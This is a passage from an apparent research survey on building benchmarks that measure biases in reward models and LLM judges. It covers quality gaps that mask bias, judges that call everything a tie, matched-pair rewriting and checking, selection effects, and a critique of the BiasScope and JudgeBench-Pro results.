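Much of the second model's 11.4% may therefore come from pairs with nearly equal scores, whose order any rewriting could change. The model may still be biased, because the figures combine nine kinds of bias, and some of them could shift scores in opposite directions. A benchmark that uses the flip share should at least report the reverse flips beside it, separately for each attribute.

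### An invented example of how the quality gap hides a bias

In this example, which uses made-up numbers, a reward model scores the better response 1 point higher on average because of its quality and adds 0.5 points to any response with an invented quotation. The rest of the difference between the two scores is normally distributed noise with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

The model ranks a pair correctly when the total difference is above zero. If g is the quality gap, b the bonus and Φ(z) the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z, the accuracies are

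$$\text{same-style: } \Phi(g) \qquad \text{conflict: } \Phi(g-b) \qquad \text{better response has the quotation: } \Phi(g+b)$$

With a gap of 1, these are Φ(1) = 84%, Φ(0.5) = 69% and Φ(1.5) = 93%. The next table repeats the calculation for other gaps and includes the flip share, assuming that adding the quotation doesn't change the noise in each pair.

| Quality gap | Same-style accuracy | Conflict accuracy | Accuracy when the better response has the quotation | Flip share |
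|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 69% | 50% | 84% | 28% |
| 1 | 84% | 69% | 93% | 18% |
| 2 | 98% | 93% | 99% | 5% |
| 3 | 99.9% | 99% | over 99.9% | 0.5% |

The bonus is 0.5 points in every row, but with a gap of 3 it barely affects the score. The flip share also falls, from 18% to 0.5%, so it doesn't reveal the bias either. In best-of-n selection, the candidates all come from one policy and are often close in quality, so half a point could easily decide which one the user sees. A builder who pairs excellent responses with terrible ones could miss this effect, report 99% accuracy and conclude that the model is robust.

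Pairs with small gaps are more sensitive to bias, but their labels are less reliable. As the gap approaches zero, a conflict pair becomes a tied pair, people find it harder to agree on which response is better, and the benchmark may count a defensible verdict as a mistake. It is safer to include several gap sizes and to report, for each size, how often people agreed on the better response and how accurate the model was on the same-style versions. Without both figures, a reader can't tell whether high conflict accuracy comes from a small bias or from easy pairs.

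If the test pairs cover several quality gaps, a benchmark can also report the gap at which the bias and the quality difference cancel out. *Artificial mental phenomena* (2019) applies a similar measure from perception research to AI models. It fits a curve to how often a model picks one of two options as the stimulus changes. The curve crosses 50% at the point of subjective equality, and a bias shifts that point from its expected place. In the invented example, the curve crosses 50% at a gap of 0 on same-style pairs and at a gap of 0.5 on conflict pairs. This shift equals the bonus, regardless of which gaps the builder chose.

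Reversing Φ gives the bonus from a single gap. An accuracy of 84% corresponds to 1.0 and an accuracy of 69% to 0.5, so the bonus is 0.5. In principle this also works for a gap of 3, but it would take an unrealistic number of pairs. With 300 pairs of each kind, the model would make about two mistakes on conflict pairs and probably none or one on same-style pairs, which is too few to estimate the bonus reliably. With a gap of 1, it would make about 93 mistakes on conflict pairs and 48 on same-style pairs.

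This calculation uses ideas from signal detection theory, which *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026) applies to language models. The theory separates sensitivity, which is how well an observer can tell two kinds of case apart, from the criterion, which is the threshold at which the observer favours one answer. Here, the quality gap measured in units of noise corresponds to sensitivity, and the bonus acts like a shift in the criterion. A model can improve on either without improving on the other, so a single accuracy figure can't represent both.

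The example depends heavily on two assumptions. The first is that the bonus simply adds to the quality gap. *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (2026) makes the same assumption when it extends the Bradley-Terry formula with terms for position, length and a judge's affinity for particular models, which ordinary logistic regression can then estimate. The second assumption is that the quotation doesn't change the amount of noise. The real quotation had a very uneven effect, which would add noise to conflict pairs and bring their accuracy closer to 50%. Reversing Φ would then give the wrong bonus. Signal detection theory has a version for unequal noise, but it needs more data than one accuracy figure per design.

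### When a judge calls everything a tie

Tied pairs need no quality gap, so they avoid the problem of easy pairs. But on their own, they can make a judge or reward model look unbiased when it is useless for choosing between responses. A judge that always answers "tie" gets a win rate of 50%, the same as an unbiased judge, and a judge that tosses a coin gets 50% on average. A reward model that gives every response the same score has a mean difference of zero, which is also the unbiased value.

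This matters most after someone has tried to remove a bias. The usual remedy for an LLM judge is an instruction to ignore the attribute, which can make the judge pick a winner less often in general. Similarly, debiasing a reward model can shrink all its score differences, including those that reflect quality.

*Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (Zhao, Wang and Chen, September 2026) tested judges for this side effect with a benchmark called TraceJudgeBench. The attribute it tests is citation-like display, such as source titles, citation markers and blocks of quoted evidence. Unlike an invented quotation, a citation can be useful, so the benchmark has to separate a citation's appearance from the support it provides. The judges see pairs in both orders and choose one response or declare a tie.

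The tied pairs come from 200 questions in HotpotQA, a dataset whose questions require facts from more than one document, and 200 in FinQA, whose questions require calculations from financial data. One HotpotQA question is whether the film-makers Scott Derrickson and Ed Wood had the same nationality. Both responses say yes and give the same evidence, but one repeats that evidence in a block of citations. On the HotpotQA pairs, with an ordinary prompt, GPT-5.5 picked the version with the citation block 85.8% of the time, Claude Sonnet 4.6 50.9% and DeepSeek V4-Flash 47.2%. Nearly all the other verdicts were ties.

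Extra length doesn't explain this, because GPT-5.5 picked the shorter response in 99.5% of comparisons when the added text was empty padding. It picked the longer response in 58.8% of comparisons when the added text was only source titles.

Zhao and colleagues then built pairs with a real difference in quality. In 100 "moderate" pairs, both responses give the correct answer, but the one with citations leaves out a necessary step. For example, one question is where the descendants of the Black Seminoles settled, and both responses answer Coahuila, Mexico. The plain response explains how the Mascogos, a community there, are connected to the Black Seminoles. The other cites a source about the Mascogos but omits the connection. Two annotators, who did not know which response was supposed to be better, both preferred the plain one in 91 of the 100 pairs.

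The judges saw these pairs under five prompts of increasing strictness. The table shows how often they picked the better, plain response under four of those prompts. Almost all the remaining verdicts were ties.

| Judge | Pick the better response | Ignore citation formatting | Correctness first, then completeness | Tie if the final answers match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 100.0% | 99.0% | 99.0% | 2.0% |
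| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100.0% | 91.0% | 71.5% | 11.0% |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash | 99.5% | 82.5% | 79.0% | 15.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 99.5% | 89.5% | 90.0% | 25.5% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 100.0% | 97.0% | 43.0% | 52.0% |

The largest drop, in the last column, is the least informative result. The prompt used there tells the judge to declare a tie when both final answers are correct, even if one response has more complete support. GPT-5.5 followed that instruction and so called 98% of the pairs ties. Zhao and colleagues treat this prompt as a stress test and do not recommend it.

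The column before it is a fairer test, because its prompt explicitly allows the judge to break a tie by completeness. Claude still called 28.5% of the comparisons ties, and Gemma 57.0%. These ties weren't concentrated on the doubtful pairs. Of the 42 pairs Claude called ties, only about five were among the nine, out of 100, that at least one annotator had also called a tie.

The loss depends on the judge and on the material. GPT-5.5 lost almost nothing under the same prompt. On 50 FinQA pairs where the worse response skips a calculation step, Claude picked the better response 94% of the time under that prompt, while DeepSeek fell to 46%.

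The first column of the table shows, as the invented example did, that a quality gap can hide a bias. GPT-5.5 strongly favoured citations on tied pairs, but it picked the plain response in every comparison of moderate pairs, even without being told to ignore citations. On 100 "soft" pairs, where the plain response was only slightly more specific, GPT-5.5 picked the version with citations 50.5% of the time. Zhao and colleagues count these as wins for the worse response, but both annotators preferred the plain response in only one of those 100 pairs, so they are close to tied pairs. The stricter prompts cut these wins to zero and replaced them mostly with ties, which the annotators had also chosen.

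A tie can thus be correct on a tied pair, reasonable on a soft pair and a failure on a moderate one. Zhao and colleagues therefore report ties separately for each kind of pair, together with two differences in win rates:

$$\Delta_{\text{citation}} = W_{\text{cited}} - W_{\text{plain}} \qquad\qquad \Delta_{\text{quality}} = W_{\text{better, plain}} - W_{\text{worse, cited}}$$

Each W is a share of all verdicts, with ties counting for neither side. The first difference should be near zero on tied pairs, and the second should be near 100% on moderate pairs. A judge that always declares a tie gets zero on both, so the second difference can be used to detect it.

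Some such judges could still pass conflict pairs with an obvious mistake. TraceJudgeBench has 150 pairs with one right and one wrong final answer, and a judge that declares a tie whenever the final answers match could get all of them right. It would also pass every tied pair. Only its results on the moderate pairs would show that it no longer distinguishes a complete explanation from an incomplete one.

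Zhao and colleagues also tried a two-step method that avoids most of the loss. The judge first converts both responses into records with fixed fields, such as the final answer, supporting facts and any missing support, and leaves out the citations. It then compares the records. With this method, all five judges picked the better response in 96.5% to 100% of comparisons on the moderate pairs, and the three commercial judges still called every tied pair a tie. On the pairs with one wrong answer, the commercial judges chose correctly 93.0% to 98.0% of the time.

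The method costs five to six times as much as a single verdict. Some of its success may also come from how the pairs were built, since the worse response in a moderate pair always lacks a piece of support and the record has a field for missing support. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that part of the judging may already happen in the first step.

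## How are matched responses written and checked?

All of these designs need two responses that differ only in the intended way. A language model usually introduces the difference, and it can easily change more than it was asked to.

In one pair that Wang and colleagues published, the prompt asks whether an update to the video game Baldur's Gate 3 lets players on different systems play together. The original response is "I can't verify information on crossplay in Baldur's Gate 3." The rewriter was supposed to add an unsourced quotation from a named official or agency, but it turned the refusal itself into a quotation from the game's developer, Larian Studios. The assistant no longer declines to answer and instead reports that the developer can't verify a fact about its own game. If a reward model scores the two versions differently, the quotation may not be the reason, so a benchmark builder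 should reject this pair.

### From a description to a draft pair

The builder starts with prompts from the topic where the search found the bias, because the effect can vanish or reverse on other topics. Someone then has to read the prompts or have a model sort them, because a prompt filed under the topic may not suit the attribute being tested. Wang and colleagues printed five random prompts from their topic on unethical behaviour. One asks whether public libraries offer free films, and another asks how to stream legally and safely on public Wi-Fi. One attribute from this topic is a checklist for reporting the behaviour to the police, which makes no sense for either prompt. For invented quotations, the builder also has to confirm that the event is made up.

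An ordinary language model can then write a base response, which must not already have the attribute. In the study by Wang and colleagues, none of the base responses had triple spaces and 1.6% had an unsourced quotation, but 33.1% already had a third tested attribute, praise for the user's vigilance as responsible scepticism. Because the researchers used the base responses unchanged as the side without the attribute, about a third of the pairs testing this praise had it on both sides, which probably made the measured effect too small. A benchmark builder can drop such pairs.

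The rewriter then adds the attribute. In their standard instructions, Wang and colleagues asked it to make a minimal, targeted change, preserve length, style and tone, and leave any mistakes alone unless the attribute required changing them. They asked it to preserve the decision to refuse or comply only in a separate test of false details. Asking for this everywhere might have prevented the Baldur's Gate error. Some attributes don't need a language model. For example, a short script can insert triple spaces without changing anything else.

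Code is also the safest way to check that the attribute is present in one response and absent from the other. *UNMASK* pairs every suspected shortcut with a line of code that tests for it. The paper also tested language models as checkers on ten simple features whose presence could be determined exactly. The best model, Qwen3-32B, agreed with the code 93.9% of the time overall, but only 84.8% on features that combined several conditions. Checking for an invented quotation requires a model or a person, because code can find quotation marks but can't determine whether anyone said the words.

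### Editing one response or both

A rewriter's habits are harder to catch than a single bad edit because they recur across the whole set. For example, *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) found that GPT-4o corrects typos even when told to change only the target attribute. If a builder uses it to add an attribute to only one response in a pair, that response also loses its typos. The reward model may then score it higher for the spelling, and the builder will mistake this for an effect of the attribute.

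Their remedy is to edit twice. The rewriter adds the attribute to the original response and then removes it from the result. The researchers compare the two rewritten versions and ignore the original. Both versions have been through the rewriter, so both should have its corrections. With Re(y, 1) for the response after adding the attribute and Re(·, 0) for removing it, the effect for one response is

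$$\delta = R\big(x,\ \mathrm{Re}(y,1)\big) - R\big(x,\ \mathrm{Re}(\mathrm{Re}(y,1),0)\big)$$

If the original already has the attribute, the rewriter removes it first and then restores it.

To test the method on an attribute with a known effect, Reber and colleagues chose whether a film review starts with a vowel, which should not matter to a reward model. They then added typos only to the reviews that start with a vowel. The table shows the scores that the reward model FsfairX gave to three versions of one such review.

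| Version | Starts with a vowel | Has typos | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Yes | Yes | −7.6 |
| Rewrite | No | No | −5.6 |
| Rewrite of the rewrite | Yes | No | −5.6 |

Comparing the original with the first rewrite suggests that an opening vowel lowers the score by two points, but comparing the two rewrites gives the correct estimate of zero. Across the dataset, the single-rewrite estimate fell further below zero as the researchers misspelled more of the words, while the double-rewrite estimate stayed close to zero.

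A second test measured the effect of length on a sentiment classifier, which should respond to whether a review is positive, not to its length. Both methods gave estimates near zero, even when the researchers selected the reviews so that longer ones were more often positive, though the single-rewrite estimate drifted slightly downwards as they strengthened that link. How much the second rewrite matters therefore depends on how the originals differ from what the rewriter tends to produce. The planted typos were an extreme case, but the problem also occurs in ordinary data. When Reber and colleagues reversed the sentiment of responses from a standard preference dataset and then reversed it back, the rewards did not return to their original distribution.

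They also applied the method to several leading reward models. It found much smaller effects of length than a plain comparison of long and short responses did, and they suggest that the well-known "length bias" may be mainly an artefact of such comparisons. However, the true effects in these models are unknown. The results are a good argument for matched pairs, but they don't show how much the second rewrite adds to the first, because the plain comparison involves no rewriting.

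The proof that the double rewrite works depends on two assumptions. The first is that the rewriter's side effects are the same whether it is adding or removing the attribute. This holds for correcting typos, which the rewriter does in both directions. It probably fails when the attribute is longer bullets, because a rewriter may add ideas when it lengthens bullets and cut ideas when it shortens them. The two versions would then differ in their ideas as well as in bullet length. The second assumption is that the side effects add the same amount to the reward whether or not the attribute is present. If a reward model rewards correct spelling only in responses that quote an official, the effect of correcting typos will not cancel exactly.

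A builder can use the two rewritten versions directly as a test pair. The extra cost is small, since Reber and colleagues paid about $60 to rewrite 25,000 reviews twice. However, the rewriter then produces both responses, so they may no longer resemble what a policy would write. The correction also applies to averages and can't fix a single bad edit like the Baldur's Gate one, so each pair still needs its own check.

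### Three rewriters and four checks

Wang and colleagues define a matched pair as two rewrites of one response, one with the attribute and one without, but in practice they edited only one response in each pair. They guarded against side effects mainly by using three rewriters from different companies, reasoning that an effect that appears with all three probably comes from the attribute.

Different rewriters give more consistent results when the attribute is precise. Ending with "Hope this helps!" had almost the same effect with all three rewriters. Using the vocabulary of cognitive psychology, which leaves far more to the rewriter, raised the reward by 2.22, 0.42 or 0.24 points, depending on the rewriter. Even rewriters that agree may share a habit that biases the results. If all three correct typos, for example, all three estimates will be wrong in the same direction.

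The researchers also ran four checks on the pairs. In the first, GPT-5-mini judged whether the rewriter had added the attribute. For 16 of the 17 candidate biases in the final test, the attribute was present in at least 91.8% of the edited responses. The exception was long, multi-sentence bullets in answers about TikTok ideas, which were present in only 77.3% of the edited responses and already in 29.7% of the originals. At most about 70% of those pairs can have differed as intended, with the attribute only in the edited response.

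Another check compared the changes in reward when two rewriters edited the same response. The correlation was 0.51 to 0.53, which is high enough to show that the changes reflected something in common, but also suggests that about half of the variation came from the particular edit. Averaging over 250 pairs evens out this variation, but it can still alter the result for a single pair, so two benchmarks built from the same prompts with different rewriters could disagree about many individual items.

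GPT-5-mini also graded how minimal the edits were, from 1 to 10. It gave 9 or 10 to 95% of the edits by Claude Haiku 4.5, 97% of those by Grok 4.1 Fast and 99% of its own. The ranking may be accurate, but a model that adds an unnecessary phrase while editing may also overlook it while grading.

In the last check, a language model guessed the attribute from pairs of responses without seeing its description. Another model rated 93% of the guesses as essentially or exactly right. This shows that the attribute was the most noticeable difference between the responses, but there could be smaller ones, since a pair could easily pass even if the rewriter had also corrected two typos.

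### Checking the finished set

Some faults show up only when the pairs are checked as a set. For example, the order of the responses can skew an LLM judge's results unless the builder varies which version comes first. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) tested five judges on 50 pairs that presented the same content in markdown (headings, bullets and bold type) and in plain prose. The markdown version always came first, so a judge that favoured the first response would have seemed to favour markdown.

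Soumik later added 50 mirrored pairs with the order reversed and averaged the results. Four of the five judges still strongly favoured markdown, with its share of verdicts 40 to 76 percentage points above that of prose. The gap for the fifth judge, GPT-4o, was 10 points.

The judges showed almost no preference for either position when both responses were identical, so the order effect may have been small from the start. But identical responses are a weak test, since a judge can call them a tie. On MT-Bench, a set of real chatbot comparisons, Soumik showed GPT-4o each pair in both orders and recorded a tie whenever the two verdicts disagreed. Ties rose from 4% to 21%, so the order must have changed the verdict on a substantial share of pairs.

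Randomising the order of the responses also reduces the bias from careless raters. In a small human study of the same markdown pairs, one volunteer chose "Response 1" all 30 times. Because Soumik had randomised the order, these answers counted as 14 votes for markdown and 16 for prose, and he excluded them. If markdown had always come first, they would have looked like a unanimous preference for it.

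For the same dataset's length pairs, a language model wrote an "expanded" version of each of 50 responses, but 16 of the expansions were shorter than the originals. Soumik corrected the scoring by measuring which response was longer, and this changed the conclusion. Three judges favoured longer responses, one slightly favoured shorter ones and one was close to neutral. One of the paper's summary claims is still that all five prefer conciseness, apparently left over from the earlier scoring. Counting the words in each response would have caught the problem before judging began.

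To catch faults that nobody has thought of, a builder can search the finished set for surface features that predict the correct verdict. *UNMASK* automates this search with GPT-4o, which reads batches of examples without their labels and proposes patterns, each with code to detect it. *UNMASK* keeps a pattern only if a statistical test finds that it is associated with a label and a second test on held-out examples confirms the association.

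On RewardBench 2, the strongest pattern in the Safety subset was an apologetic refusal, with an odds ratio of 161. An odds ratio divides the odds that a response is correct when it has a feature by the odds when it lacks it, so 1 means no association. Essentially every response with an apologetic refusal was the correct choice (reported precision 1.00). In the Focus subset, length and formatting dominated the patterns associated with wrong responses. In the subset on precise instructions, none of the 95 candidate patterns passed.

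A test can have a high odds ratio and still be sound. Refusing is often the right response to a dangerous request, so a reward model that favours refusals on such prompts may be scoring them correctly. The apology is more suspicious, and a builder could test it with pairs of refusals that differ only in whether they apologise. A feature can also predict the label without affecting the model. In a separate experiment on whether one sentence follows from another, the pattern with the highest odds ratio (10.0) had no reliable effect on either of the two classifiers.

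Some of these associations are deliberate in a bias benchmark. In a set of conflict pairs, the worse response always contains the invented quotation. But if the quotation also makes every worse response longer, a reward model that favours short answers will get a perfect score even if it ignores the quotation. RewardBench has a similar accidental regularity in the answer format of its mathematics items. Searches like *UNMASK* can find unintended patterns like these only if code can express them, so they would probably miss a difference in tone or reasoning.

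### Who decides that a preference is a fault

The checks so far establish how two responses differ, but not which one is better. Someone still has to confirm that the attribute leaves quality unchanged in a tied pair, and that the worse response in a conflict pair is still worse after the edit.

Wang and colleagues relied mostly on their judge model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to decide which of the reward model's preferences were legitimate, but the judge may share the reward model's bias. If both models favor an attribute, the search treats the preference as legitimate and discards the attribute, so it never reaches the benchmark.

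In Soumik's human study, two people chose the markdown version 57% of the time on 30 pairs, while four of the five judges chose it 73% to 97% of the time. A search using any of those four judges would have classified a reward model's preference for markdown as justified. The human standard is also weak, because one of the two annotators was Soumik himself and they agreed on only 53% of the pairs. With so few pairs, the gap between the annotators and the judge at 73% may be due to chance, although the judge at 97% clearly differs from them.

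The choice of rewriter may also affect the judge's preferences. In the final test by Wang and colleagues, the judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, picked the edited version 36% of the time on average when Claude Haiku had written it, 30% when GPT-5-mini had, and 24% when Grok had. Claude Haiku may have made the best edits, or the judge may favour text from a related model. When Claude Haiku was the rewriter, the judge slightly favoured responses that described common mistakes that get people caught, but it clearly disfavoured them with the other two rewriters. Someone who had built the test set with only Claude Haiku would have concluded that this attribute was harmless.

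*UNMASK* reduces the risk by using unrelated models to write and check the edits. GPT-4o removes a shortcut from a text, and Qwen3-32B then works out the correct label without seeing the intended one. If the two labels differ, GPT-4o tries again. A human reviewer who read 100 accepted edits found that 94 had kept their correct label and 98 had lost the shortcut. The failures were subtle, such as softening "never" to "rarely". This audit covered text classification, where the labels are fairly clear. Deciding which of two chatbot answers is better is usually harder, so a bias benchmark probably needs more than one reviewer, and the builder should report how often the reviewers agreed.

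### Measuring again on fresh prompts

A search tests hundreds of attributes and keeps the strongest, which tends to exaggerate their effects. Suppose a search tests 320 attributes on 32 pairs each, and none of them has any effect. If the score differences have a standard deviation of 2.4 points, roughly what it was for triple spaces, each attribute's average difference has a standard error of about 0.42 points. The largest of the 320 averages will typically be about 2.9 standard errors above zero, or 1.2 points. Chance alone would then produce an apparent effect roughly as large as the one triple spaces had in the final test.

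Real effects are exaggerated too. If the true effects are normally distributed around zero with standard deviation τ, and the measurement has standard error s, the best estimate of the true effect behind a measured effect m is

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{true effect} \mid m] = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + s^2}\, m$$

When τ is 0.5 and each attribute has 32 pairs, a measured effect of 1.5 points suggests a true effect of about 0.9. With 250 pairs, it suggests about 1.4. A larger sample helps, but the cleanest solution is to measure the chosen attributes again on prompts that weren't used to choose them.

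Wang and colleagues tested their candidates in two rounds, and 7 of the 17 that passed the first failed the second. Four had no reliable effect on the reward, and for the other three the judge did not reliably favour the version without the attribute. Some of the seven may have passed the first round by luck, but the second round also had a stricter threshold. Measured effects can also grow. Triple spaces raised the reward by 0.41 points when they first came up in the search and by 1.27 points in the final test with the same rewriter.

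GPT-5-mini was the only rewriter during the search, so the search also selected for that model's own editing habits, and testing on fresh prompts does not undo this. In the final test, its edits had the largest effect of the three rewriters for 12 of the 17 candidates. Averaged over all 17, they raised the reward by 2.03 points, against 1.31 for Claude Haiku and 0.80 for Grok. GPT-5-mini may just make bolder edits, but selection would produce the same pattern. The estimates from Claude Haiku and Grok, which the search did not use, are therefore the safer guide to a bias's strength.

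The same error can enter if a builder keeps only the pairs that the target model ranks wrongly because they seem to show the bias most clearly. If the target model ranks 30% of the triple-space pairs correctly, dropping those pairs lowers its score to zero. A second model with the same bias but different random errors would still rank some of the remaining pairs correctly, so it would look more robust. To compare models fairly, the builder has to accept or reject each pair without looking at how any model scored it.

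## What happened when automatically found biases were made into a benchmark?

JudgeBench-Pro is a set of 1,178 conflict pairs built from biases that language models found and named. *BIASSCOPE* (Lai, Ou and colleagues, 2026) describes the benchmark and the search behind it, called BiasScope, and reports that four of five strong LLM judges did no better than guessing on the new pairs. How much of that result comes from bias depends on which biases the search accepted and how the researchers chose the pairs.

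### A search that starts from a judge's mistakes

BiasScope uses two language models: the target judge and a larger "teacher", which was Qwen2.5-72B in the main experiments. It also needs a starting list of known biases. Lai and colleagues supplied seven, including preferences for length, appeals to authority, a particular position in the prompt, and text described as a revised version.

In each round, the teacher rewrites each rejected response in RewardBench to add a bias drawn at random from the list. The target judge compares the rewritten response with the chosen one and explains its verdict. BiasScope keeps the cases where the judge picked the rejected response and prompts the judge to justify that choice in more detail, on the theory that a longer defense of a mistake reveals more of the reasons for it. Adding this second explanation raised the number of accepted biases from 25 to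 27 for one judge and from 43 to 48 for another.

The teacher then reads each wrong verdict and its explanation, decides whether a cognitive bias caused the mistake, and if so, names and defines the bias. It merges near-duplicates and drops any bias already on the list.

BiasScope tests the remaining candidates on a second dataset, JudgeBench. Tan, Zhuang and colleagues built it (*JUDGEBENCH*, 2025) because stronger models write more sophisticated responses, which need stronger judges. Its 620 pairs cover general knowledge, logical reasoning, mathematics and code. GPT-4o wrote 350 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote 270. One response in each pair is objectively correct and the other contains a subtle mistake.

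For every candidate bias, the teacher rewrites all the rejected responses in JudgeBench to show that bias, and the judge compares the pairs again. The candidate passes if

$$\text{Err}_{\text{after}} > \text{Err}_{\text{before}}$$

where Err is the share of pairs on which the judge picks the wrong response. Accepted biases join the list, and the teacher can use them for rewriting in the next round. The search ends when a round adds nothing new, or after four rounds.

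Lai and colleagues ran BiasScope on seven small open models. The last column of the table is the average over all the biases accepted for each judge.

| Target judge | Biases accepted | Error before | Error after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 48 | 48.6% | 53.1% |
| InternLM3-8B | 19 | 45.3% | 50.7% |
| Mistral-7B | 41 | 43.9% | 51.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 27 | 43.4% | 48.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 29 | 41.7% | 52.5% |
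| Qwen2.5-14B | 19 | 37.7% | 47.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 14 | 36.9% | 42.7% |

The edits raised the judges' error rates by an average of 6.9 percentage points. The rise was largest in mathematics (11.1 points), where every judge had made the fewest mistakes before the edits. Lai and colleagues conclude that easy domains are more vulnerable to bias. But a judge that guesses is wrong 50% of the time, so any edit that merely makes a pair harder to judge will also push the error rate towards 50%, and the rise can be largest where the judge started out best. Only error rates clearly above 50% show that something draws the judge to the wrong response. For example, Llama-3.1-8B was wrong on 61.5% of the coding pairs after the edits, although it had already been wrong on 52.4% before them.

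The number of accepted biases fell from 48 to 27 to 19 as the Qwen2.5 judges got larger, which Lai and colleagues take as a sign that stronger judges are more stable. But the count also depends on the search. For the same Llama judge, it was 29 with Qwen2.5-72B as the teacher, 19 with GPT-OSS-120B and 9 with GPT-OSS-20B. For Mistral-7B, a single round found 12 biases in a quarter of the RM-Bench data and 27 in all of it. A weak judge also makes more mistakes, which gives the teacher more material, so part of the trend may be unrelated to how biased the judges are.

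### How little it takes to pass

The acceptance rule requires only a higher error rate, with no minimum increase or significance test. Lai and colleagues published results for all 14 biases accepted for Qwen3-8B. The weakest is "moral licensing", the tendency to accept unethical content when it comes with ethical caveats. It raised the error rate from 36.7% to 37.1%, a difference of two or three verdicts in 620. The error rate on the unedited pairs varied between 36.6% and 37.1% from round to round, with the same judge and pairs.

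A candidate with no real effect can easily pass this test. Suppose a rewrite changes 60 of the 620 verdicts, and each change is equally likely to be for better or worse. About 45% of such candidates would then raise the error rate and join the list. With 60 changed verdicts, the rise would have to reach about 2.6 points to be significant at the 5% level. Twelve of the 14 biases raised the error rate by at least 3.8 points and would probably pass a significance test. The other two, moral licensing and "stereotype bias", added 0.8 points and would not.

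Most of the edits therefore changed the judge's verdicts, but it is less clear that the named biases were responsible. The teacher edits only the rejected response, and it is instructed to aim for "clarity, logical flow, persuasiveness" in every rewrite. A 72-billion-parameter teacher may make a wrong answer more convincing just by polishing it, whichever bias it was told to add. Reber and colleagues' double rewrite would reduce this problem, as would a control in which the teacher rewrites the response without being given a bias.

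The list of biases found in Qwen2.5-1.5B adds to this suspicion. It contains both a "simplification bias" towards simple explanations and a "complexity bias" towards complicated ones, as well as a "clarity bias" towards concise responses and an "elaboration bias" towards detailed ones. If the judge makes more mistakes both when the wrong answer becomes simpler and when it becomes more complicated, the more likely cause is something the two rewrites have in common, though the judge may favour different styles on different questions.

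The weak results for Qwen3-8B suggest that not every rewrite made a wrong answer more convincing. If they all had, moral licensing and stereotype bias should have raised the error rate too. However, neither bias has much to do with a mathematics problem, so the teacher may have barely changed most of those responses.

Lai and colleagues checked two other explanations. The first is that the teacher sometimes corrects the mistake in the rejected response, so picking it is no longer wrong. They used GPT-OSS-120B to compare the final answers in each pair, which gave matches in 6.6% of the original pairs and 8.5% of the rewritten ones. That difference of about two points can't account for an average rise of 6.9 points, but it is large enough to matter for a bias that adds only 0.4 points.

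The other explanation is length. On RewardBench, the rewritten responses were about 31% longer than the originals, even though the teacher was told to keep the length the same. The rewritten responses raised the error rate by 21.5 points for Llama-3.1-8B and 20.0 for Mistral-7B. When the researchers cut them back to their original length, the increases shrank to 3.0 and 1.4 points. Responses rewritten only to be longer and then cut the same way gave slightly lower error rates than the originals, so Lai and colleagues conclude that length is not the key factor.

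That claim is too strong, because cutting the extra length removed about nine tenths of the rise. Length probably accounts for less than that, since cutting a response also removes its ending, which may contain the conclusion. Rewriting the responses to their original length would be a fairer test.

A training experiment gives some further support to the biases. The researchers had the teacher add them to UltraFeedback, a preference dataset, and trained two judges on the rewritten data with DPO. Error rates on RewardBench fell from 14.3% to 13.3% for Mistral-7B and from 21.5% to 20.3% for Llama-3.1-8B. Training on the original UltraFeedback data raised them to 20.6% and 23.2%. The rewritten data was clearly better, but this doesn't show that the bias labels are accurate, because persuasive wrong answers could make good training material even if the labels are wrong. The biases also came from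 mistakes on RewardBench, the benchmark used to measure the improvement.

### From 6,200 drafts to 1,178 pairs

To build JudgeBench-Pro, Lai and colleagues took ten of the biases found in Qwen2.5-1.5B and had BiasScope add each one to the rejected response of all 620 JudgeBench pairs, which gave 6,200 drafts. Another model, Qwen3-32B, then judged every draft twice, once with the responses in each order, and the researchers kept the 1,341 drafts it got wrong both times.

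Four researchers reviewed these drafts. At least two checked each pair independently, and the other two settled any disagreement. For code and open-ended questions, they also consulted three language models. They removed 163 pairs in which both responses had the same outcome, which left 1,178. The reviewers' agreement was very high, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.92 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level). The final rejected responses average 488 tokens, 8.4% more than before the rewriting, so length should matter much less here than it did on RewardBench.

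The researchers then compared how often five judges, all released in 2024 or 2025, picked the wrong response on the two benchmarks.

| Judge | Error on JudgeBench | Error on JudgeBench-Pro | Rise in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 36.7% | 74.7% | 38.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 37.4% | 67.5% | 30.1 |
| Kimi-K2 | 27.4% | 56.0% | 28.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 23.4% | 47.5% | 24.1 |
| Doubao-Seed-1.6 | 11.9% | 20.4% | 8.5 |

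Three judges did worse than chance. The claim about four of the five also counts DeepSeek-V3.1, whose error rate was slightly better than chance, but not by a statistically clear margin. The average rise was 25.9 points, and the average error rate was 53.2%. The paper's section on these results mistakenly gives 25.9 as the average error rate.

The filter makes this rise hard to interpret, because it kept drafts that Qwen3-32B got wrong whether or not the model had been right before the rewriting. If the rewriting had no effect and another judge failed on the same 30% of JudgeBench questions as Qwen3-32B, the filter would keep only those questions, and the other judge's error rate would go from 30% to 100% without any bias. Real judges share only some of their mistakes, so the effect would be smaller but in the same direction.

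Lai and colleagues state that their reviewers confirmed that the mistakes came from bias. However, the review they describe checks whether the two answers are equivalent. This guards against wrong labels but doesn't show how a judge would have ruled without the edit. Lai and colleagues follow *Justice or Prejudice?* in treating any verdict for the edited wrong response as a sign of bias. A flip share, which counts only pairs the judge had ranked correctly before the edit, would have excluded questions the judge couldn't answer even without it. A simpler remedy would be to report each judge's error rate on the unedited versions of the same 1,178 pairs.

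Doubao-Seed-1.6's results show how much the score still depends on ability. Its error rate on reasoning questions fell from 5.3% on JudgeBench to 2.0% on JudgeBench-Pro, but its error rate on knowledge questions, which a judge can't always work out, rose from 19.4% to 30.5%. Its low overall error rate may therefore come from better reasoning as well as weaker biases.

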